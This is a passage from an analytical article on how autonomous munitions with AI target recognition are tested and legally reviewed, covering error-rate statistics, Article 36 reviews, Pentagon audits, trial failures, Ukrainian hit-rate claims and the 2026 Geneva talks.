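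The bill's prospects may improve in January. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chairman, he could give the bill a hearing, but the president could still refuse to sign it.

### Speed or stricter review?

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay is itself dangerous, because soldiers without a working defence against drones remain at risk while they wait. They also expect opponents to adapt faster than a bureaucratic process can follow. West and Strasiser describe their goal as "a system built to adapt at scale", not any particular drone. The US government also argued in a March 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If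 so, a slow review could lead to the deaths of civilians as well as soldiers.

Supporters of stricter review doubt that the present rules are adequate, even when everyone follows them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, though it accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process. Senator Gallego told NOTUS that Congress should be deliberative "before we just run head on into it, because bad things could happen". Coons and Reed's bill would make it policy to maximise the use of autonomy, provided that people keep "continuous and rigorous" oversight.

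The case for speed is strongest for a supervised weapon that shoots down drones, because its targets are machines and people are exposed without it. The case is weaker for the example munition, because it can kill a busload of people by mistake and nobody may be able to stop it. The humanitarian argument depends on accuracy, which a programme has to demonstrate for its own recognition model because a general claim about automation can't establish how one munition classifies harvesters in snow.

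West and Strasiser are right that people can learn more from a contest against an adaptive opponent than from a file of certificates, but what they learn depends on the scoring. If a competition counts only the tanks each munition hits, the winner may be the model that most readily accepts any vehicle as a target. The organisers could put empty buses and ambulances on the range and disqualify any munition that attacks one. This would add little time and give the approvers some evidence about civilian vehicles, which their fielding checklist does not specifically require.

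## What must a legal review of the weapon learn from the tests?

An autonomous munition also needs approval from military lawyers, who cannot decide from test scores alone because the law of armed conflict forbids certain weapons and attacks without specifying acceptable error rates. The lawyers therefore have to work out which measurements are relevant to each rule, request them early enough, and decide what they mean.

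### Who has to review new weapons?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. Article 36 sets no procedure for the review, and states do not have to publish their reviews.

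The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, before the protocol existed. The United States accepts that other rules of war ban indiscriminate weapons, and a state cannot know whether it obeys those rules if it never checks its weapons. Lawyers dispute whether Article 36 also binds states outside the protocol. On 4 September 2026, Türkiye told a UN meeting in Geneva that each state should conduct reviews under its own obligations, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

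Türkiye also said that nothing in the text under discussion should require states to share source code or training data. This matters to countries that import munitions, because Article 36 gives a buyer the same duty to review a weapon as its maker. If the seller keeps its data secret, the buyer's lawyer can still commission tests on new pictures, but cannot find out which conditions were missing from the training data.

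Reviewers have traditionally asked whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and left the lawfulness of each attack to the commander. The example munition's software makes part of the attack decision in flight, so its reviewer must also ask whether a commander who releases it can comply with the three main rules on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### Distinction

Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only military objectives. A weapon is unlawful if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective. For the example munition, the lawyer needs false-acceptance rates for each kind of protected object, measured in every season, lighting condition and terrain that the approval will cover.

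The law protects some of the enemy army's vehicles and people, including armoured ambulances and crews that have surrendered. If testers show the model 50 different armoured ambulances and it accepts none as a target, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate for ambulances is still 5.8 per cent, or about 1 in 17. A lawyer who hears only that there were "no errors" could easily miss this. The test should include ambulances whose red cross is covered by mud or snow, since those look most like troop carriers.

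The protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally in civilian use, such as a house, is not a military target. In a recognition model, the measure of doubt is a confidence figure. If the model is well calibrated and the weapon strikes at 80 per cent confidence or more, one in five of the objects that only just pass is not a target. Engineers can measure that error rate, but they can't tell the lawyer whether a soldier with the same doubt could lawfully fire.

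Tests also cannot measure what the sensor doesn't show. When a tank's crew surrenders, a test may only confirm that the model labels the tank the same way before and after. The lawyer then has to restrict how units use the weapon, for example by forbidding its release where enemy crews have begun to surrender.

### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. So the lawyer needs to know how far from the aim point the munition lands, how far its effects reach, and how often it attacks a tank with people nearby. Testers can put dummies or an empty bus beside a target vehicle, by day and by night, and count how often the munition still attacks.

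Suppose the trials show that people within 35 metres of the aim point are at risk. A circle of that radius covers about 0.38 hectares. It would contain an average of 0.4 people on farmland with one person per hectare, but about eight in a village with 20 per hectare. These averages can mislead because people gather in houses and at bus stops.

The commander must make this judgement before release, for every place where the munition might strike in the next 20 minutes. If the munition cannot detect bystanders, their safety depends only on her knowledge of the area. No formula defines "excessive", and engineers cannot tell her the military value of destroying the tank, which depends on whether it is leading an assault or has broken down far behind the front.

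It is less clear whether mistaken strikes belong in this comparison. The rule covers the side effects of attacking a military objective, and hitting a bus by mistake is not a side effect in the usual sense. A cautious lawyer would count the expected mistakes anyway, since the commander knows about them in advance.

### Precautions

People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose the means that will do the least harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if they learn that the target is not a military one. Much of this depends on what people can do after the weapon is released. Testers should therefore send cancellation orders at different moments in the flight, including the last seconds, and record how many take effect. The trials should include jamming and hills that block the data link.

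Testers should measure how often operators notice the model's wrong choices in time, as well as how often the link works. If the link works on 60 per cent of flights, and operators with a working link notice half of the wrong choices in time, they will prevent only 30 per cent of the wrongful strikes. A review that assumed the operator's veto would prevent them all would greatly overestimate the protection.

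The duty to choose the least harmful means requires a different kind of test, which compares the munition with other available weapons against the same targets and civilian vehicles. A programme that tests only its own munition will not produce that comparison. Engineers can report which options are technically possible, but whether an option is feasible also depends on the danger to the unit, the time it has and the weapons it has left.

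### Is there an acceptable rate of mistakes?

A commander who strikes the wrong object through an honest and reasonable mistake has not broken the rule of distinction. A measured error rate complicates that defence, because she can estimate before release roughly how many mistakes to expect. With the 4 per cent chance per flight calculated earlier, 100 flights would produce about four attacks on civilian vehicles, although nobody could predict which flights would cause them.

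No treaty sets a maximum error rate. A fixed limit would give testers a clear goal and keep reviewers from quietly accepting more risk under pressure. But it would treat an empty desert and a market road alike, and a programme might stop improving its model once it met the limit. The lawyer could instead tie approval to the measured rate. The review might allow the munition's release only where scouts expect no more than 40 civilian vehicles, because the tests support the claimed rate only up to that amount of traffic.

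Some governments prefer to compare autonomous weapons with people. In September 2026, Russia told states, without offering measurements, that such weapons have big advantages and can do less harm, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Even if tests showed that human crews and a model make equally many mistakes on average, their mistakes could be distributed very differently. Suppose crews wrongly attack 1 bus in 50, at random, while the model always attacks one of 50 equally common types of bus and never the others. If 50 crews and 50 munitions each meet one bus in a region where every bus is the same type, the crews will make about one mistake. The munitions will usually make none, but if the region uses the type the model attacks, they will attack all 50 buses.

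If the munition performs worse than soldiers in the comparison, that is a strong argument against using it, because attackers must choose the least harmful of the means available to them. Each attack must still comply with the rules, even if a soldier would have done worse, so a good result is not enough to make the munition lawful.

### When is a weapon too unpredictable?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and would limit the rest to targets that are military objectives "by nature". The example munition fits that limit well because a tank is military by nature, whereas a bus full of troops is military only because of how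 the army is using it.

The ban on unpredictability is harder to apply. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable path. Even with conventional artillery, nobody can predict exactly where one shell will land, but gunners know how widely their shells scatter, so they can judge which targets they can attack lawfully. In the same way, a lawyer can anticipate a recognition model's effects without predicting each answer, if its error rate is known and stable in the conditions of use.

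GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's expert group on these weapons, follows similar reasoning. It would prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under that wording, a unit might lawfully release the example munition in July but not in February snow, where nobody has measured its errors. This is more useful to the programme than calling the whole weapon indiscriminate, because it shows which tests are missing. If the error rate varied unpredictably even within tested conditions, the case for a complete ban would be much stronger.

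### Does an update need a new legal review?

Article 36 covers new weapons but does not define when a modified weapon becomes a new one. Under the December draft, states should review changes that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Retraining the recognition model changes how the munition identifies targets, but nobody knows whether the impact is significant until testers have run the new version, so the tests have to come before the decision about whether to review.

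In *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2023), the military ethicists Regan and Davidovic argue that a state's moral duties begin while it prepares for war, and that testing and evaluation should continue throughout a weapon's life. Continued testing covers a case that a rule about modifications to the weapon misses, in which the enemy changes its vehicles but the munition's software stays the same.

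A full legal review of every monthly update could leave troops with outdated software. The lawyer can avoid most of that delay by specifying in the first review what would require another one. Testers would run every new set of weights on the old test scenes, and the lawyer would review the weapon again if errors rose for any protected class or if units wanted to use the munition somewhere new. An update that only improved the results could go ahead under the existing approval.

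### What states agreed in 2026

Some states at the Geneva talks want each country to run its own reviews, while others want a treaty. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument, while Austria wants one, partly to avoid "a myriad of national approaches". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate by the end of the March session.

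The December draft recommended that states test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026) that these recommendations should become part of a binding treaty.

The experts' chair circulated a new draft on 3 September. It asked states to ensure that a weapon "can be understood", because he said actual understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That is a weaker test, since a state could meet it with a thorough report even if no commander read it. In the discussion that followed, also transcribed by the United Nations, a speaker from Nottingham University objected that "adequately reliable" had no clear meaning and proposed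 defining reliability as the probability of correct function, which testers could at least estimate. Chile and Stop Killer Robots also objected that the draft no longer required weapons to be explainable.

The convention's 128 member states agreed on the final elements the next night, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed. In the chair's summary, the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The chair did not mention testing separately, so the December wording is only a guide to the final text. The wording on legal reviews seems to have changed from "should" to "must", but Türkiye stated for the record that "must" only restates duties that each state already has.

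The experts also chose a definition that could cover more munitions than the American one. The chair said that it depends on what a system can do, not on its designer's purpose. Under the Geneva definition, a munition might therefore count as autonomous if its software can choose targets from a whole class, even if the Pentagon exempts it from senior review because crews will use it only against selected vehicles.

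Before the convention's Review Conference in November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on new rules, AP reports. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the result, and some observers want states to prepare for talks elsewhere. A lawyer who reviews the example munition before 2028 will probably have no new international standard for tests.

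### The 2023 Political Declaration

The most specific international promise about testing is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which is not a treaty. The US State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise to test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating, they should check that its critical safety features have not got worse. They should also take steps such as legal reviews.

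By late 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. An endorsement creates no legal duty and needs no renewal, so it is unclear how many of the 58 still stand by the commitments. National rules are better evidence of a state's commitment. Britain's JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, and the American directive requires checks on safety features after a change, although the Pentagon is now rewriting it.

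## How much of this evidence do real programmes produce?

Programmes may not collect the evidence that rules require. Public information about actual practice comes mainly from government audits, press reports of trials, and claims about drones in Ukraine. Most of it concerns whole weapons or the offices that oversee them, and very little concerns a recognition model's errors.

### The audit of ten AI projects

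The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how far AI projects in the Department of Defense followed the department's six tenets of responsible AI. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the military services and defence agencies, about one project each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, so the answers were more than a year old when the review was published.

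Several of the ten projects involve target recognition. The Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* lists AI sensors that would help the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle track enemy drones, and recognition software for the Navy's uncrewed vessels, but no munition. The audit is therefore evidence about how the department manages similar software, but only indirect evidence about weapons like the example munition.

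| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Project requirements that match the tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | 9 had created them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

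The six teams that identified risks may be doing better than the four that did not. New software for use in war nearly always carries some risk, so a team that has found none may not have looked. It may also have been too early in the project to have found any. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, KJZZ reports.

The answers about requirements matter most for testing. A contractor has little reason to photograph ambulances in snow if the requirements don't cover them. But a project without requirements that match the tenets has not necessarily broken a rule, because the tenets come from a 2021 memo that, as Czyz pointed out, is "not a department instruction". An autonomous weapon would also have to satisfy the 2023 directive, whose testing rules are binding.

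Two written responses describe obstacles that better management alone would not remove. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the audit, reports an Air Force official's complaint that the makers of proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. That puts the department's own testers in the same position as a country that imports a munition from a secretive seller. A Marine Corps official said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, which is a serious gap for target recognition because pictures of enemy vehicles are often classified.

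#### What ten answers can show

The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was higher. GAO did not choose its ten projects at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of ten, finding four projects without matching requirements would be consistent with anything from 12 to 74 per cent of all projects.

The survey still shows that these gaps exist in projects whose officials knew that auditors were asking, but it doesn't show how common the gaps are or how well any of the software works. The seven officials who expected continuous monitoring were describing a plan. To learn whether monitoring happens, auditors would have to return after deployment and ask for the records.

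The findings on staff and committees are firmer, because they come from the department's own records and officials. The Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include rigorous testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months.

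The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as the same thing as operationally effective AI. Daniels has the better case on recognition models, because a programme that skips tests in snow may field a munition that cannot find tanks as well as one that accepts harvesters as targets.

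### What the operational testers report

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 came out in March 2026. The munitions findings reported in the press concern guidance, reliability and unfinished trials, and none includes an error rate for target recognition.

The AARGM-ER missile, which succeeded in one of three test firings that year, is also hard to test. Its range and advanced features exceed what most test sites can accommodate, so the Navy has to coordinate several sites for a meaningful trial, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*. A munition that searches a wide area for 20 minutes could have the same problem, because its testers would need a large stretch of closed land with varied terrain and enough vehicles, including civilian ones.

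According to the same report, a new infrared sensor for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter could detect realistic targets at useful distances, but problems found in operational testing limited its effectiveness in air-to-air combat. Similarly, a seeker could detect every vehicle in the marked area but be of limited use because it delivers pictures too late, or too unreliably, for the munition to act on them.

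A weapon that has been used in combat may still have a part that needs testing. The Air Force used the GBU-57 bomb against Iran in June 2025, but DOT&E's report still urged the service to fund adequate testing of a new smart fuze for it, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*. An assessor told that a munition is combat-proven should ask whether the munition used in combat had the components now up for approval.

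Future reports may contain less evidence. After the department cut DOT&E's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30, the office reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152, but that still raised the load from about two programmes per authorised post to five. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 relays these figures from the magazine Responsible Statecraft. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's warning that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive. These are worse than known shortfalls because nobody can warn the crews about them or formally accept the risk.

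### When newer makers' drones fail in trials

Several newer companies promise to develop weapons faster than traditional contractors, and the press has reported some of their failures. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Virtus, a strike drone made by the German company Stark, missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark treated crashes as a normal part of development.

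Four misses are too small a sample to give a good estimate of how often the drone misses, but they are a good reason for a buyer to demand more trials. If the attempts were independent, a drone with a true hit rate of 53 per cent would still miss four times running about 5 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, four hits would have been consistent with a failure rate of 53 per cent.

Anduril, an American company, faced similar reports a month later. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats running the company's software rejected commands during a US Navy exercise and sat idle. Other accounts described crashes of its Altius drone, which can carry a warhead. Anduril replied that a company that tests quickly and often should expect failures.

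These reports describe different kinds of fault. The boats' behaviour points to the software, or to how engineers had connected it to the vessels. The designers may even have intended the boats to go idle as a fail-safe. That response can work for a boat because it floats, but a munition that stopped acting on commands in flight would come down somewhere. A crash or a miss is harder to interpret because an engine, a battery, the navigation or the guidance software could have caused it, and press accounts seldom include the engineers' investigation.

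None of these reports identifies an error by a recognition model, but that is not evidence that such models work well. A drone that crashes on the way to its target provides no test of its recognition model. If six out of ten rounds fail before a vehicle enters their seekers' field of view, the trial produces at most four results about recognition.

The companies' defence is reasonable for development flights, because engineers learn more from a drone that fails on a test range than from one they never push hard enough to fail. It is less convincing when a customer is deciding whether to buy. The company and the customer can settle the matter by agreeing before each flight whether it is an experiment or a demonstration, and then counting every demonstration.

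### The claimed hit rates from Ukraine

Combat in Ukraine has produced much bigger numbers. The best-known is a 2025 CSIS study's claim that autonomous guidance raised the share of drone attacks that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. CSIS did not publish a count of launches that others could use to check these figures.

A large improvement is plausible because of how the drones work. The operator of an ordinary strike drone steers by live video until impact, but the picture often breaks up near the end, when the drone descends behind trees or hills or flies into jamming. With AI-assisted terminal guidance, the operator chooses a target on the screen while the picture is still good. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone the rest of the way, so the attack can still succeed if the link is lost in the last few hundred metres.

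The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, reported on the website War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's flights hit the intended target and exploded properly. When he included missions the unit had to decline because of weather, jamming or technical trouble, the figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. A rate of 75 per cent would be five times the middle of CSIS's baseline, but only about 1.7 times the 43 per cent Jajcay counted without AI guidance. One unit's record cannot represent a whole army, but Jajcay stated what he had counted, which most claims leave out.

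The invented figures below show how much the choice can matter. Suppose commanders request 100 attacks, crews launch 75 drones, the software locks on to a target in 45 flights, and 36 drones hit.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack requested | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Every drone launched | 75 | 36 | 48% |
| Every flight in which the software locked on | 45 | 36 | 80% |

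A maker can honestly advertise 80 per cent, which is the right figure for judging the tracking software. But a commander deciding how many drones to bring needs one of the lower figures.

Crews may also use the new drones on easier targets. Suppose both kinds of drone hit 60 per cent of parked vehicles and 10 per cent of moving ones. Crews who send 100 ordinary drones against 20 parked and 80 moving vehicles would score 20 hits. If they sent 100 AI-assisted drones against 90 parked and 10 moving vehicles, they would score 55. The hit rate would nearly triple even though the software made no difference. A fair comparison would match the targets, the jamming and the skill of the crews, or assign the drones to crews at random.

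The figures are also of little use for assessing a munition that picks its own targets. In these attacks a person usually decides what the object is, and the software only has to keep tracking it. A hit rate of 80 per cent would therefore be evidence of how well the software tracks and steers, but not of how often a recognition model, searching without an operator, mistakes a bus for a tank.

### Does combat count as validation?

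Combat provides the real conditions of use that validation requires. The enemy jams, hides and adapts in ways no test team would have thought of. Ukrainian units launch drones in numbers no test programme could afford, and a second drone often films the strike from overhead, so a record can survive even though the weapon does not. A fault can lead to a software change within weeks.

The records have weaknesses that a test range avoids. Testers know what every vehicle on a range is, but video of a burning wreck may not show whether the vehicle was already out of action or who was in it. Ukraine's government gives units points for hits recorded on video, which they exchange for equipment. This produces a large archive of hits but gives units no reason to upload misses. The drones, their software and the enemy's jamming also change constantly, so a year's total may combine results from many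 different weapons.

Few civilians drive along the front line, so attacks there provide little evidence about the most important error, which is mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target. Suppose the example munition made 1,000 attacks there and never hit a civilian vehicle. If its recognition model assessed only 20 civilian vehicles, the record would still be consistent with the model accepting almost 14 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. A unit that took this record as proof that the model was reliable and released the same munition near a town could expect many wrongful attacks.

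Combat records are therefore useful validation evidence for some claims but almost no evidence for others. A complete log of launches, including misses and aborted flights, could support a claim about how often the munition reaches and hits armoured vehicles on that front under that year's jamming, provided someone outside the unit judged the video. To measure false acceptances, assessors would still need labelled pictures of civilian vehicles. They would need these pictures before the first combat flight, because the people in such vehicles have not consented to a trial.

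### A dispute over a different kind of AI

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use AI for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not set limits on military operations. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 13 October the company asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to that label, Bot Mutiny reports. Claude is a general-purpose language model, which answers open-ended requests in words, while a munition's recognition model only assigns labels to what a sensor detects. Testers can measure a recognition model against a library of labelled pictures, but no library could cover everything someone might ask Claude.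 Anthropic's doubts about its models therefore do not measure how well a seeker distinguishes tanks from buses, and the Pentagon's right to use a model lawfully would not show that the model works.

### What outsiders cannot check

The public record shrank in 2026, when the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from public view and moved them to an internal network, Lebanon24 reports. The Pentagon's stated reason is that an opponent could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports and identify American weaknesses. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department expects its cuts to DOT&E to save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

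Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to justify the cuts and the loss of the public reports. In their letter, quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, they noted that the Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the office, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defence gun had failed its tests. Officials under President Biden also tried to restrict the reports, but backed down after public objections.

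The Pentagon's worry is partly justified for recognition models. An enemy who saw the error rates for each kind of camouflage would know which kind to buy. Even a very low false-acceptance rate for buses could help an enemy willing to disguise a tank as one. Secrecy still allows some independent scrutiny, because members of Congress and officials with clearances can see such figures. But it excludes most of the researchers who might notice that 12,000 test pictures show only 600 vehicles.

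Companies also keep their training data and test results secret as commercial property. Outsiders then hear about the trials that a maker announces and the failures that somebody leaks, and neither group is a representative sample. A munition with no reported failures may work well, or it may have flown only a few times, with any failures kept secret.

A programme could help outsiders a great deal, and an enemy hardly at all, by publishing how many trials it ran, how many rounds it excluded and why, who held the test pictures, and how many different civilian vehicles those pictures showed.
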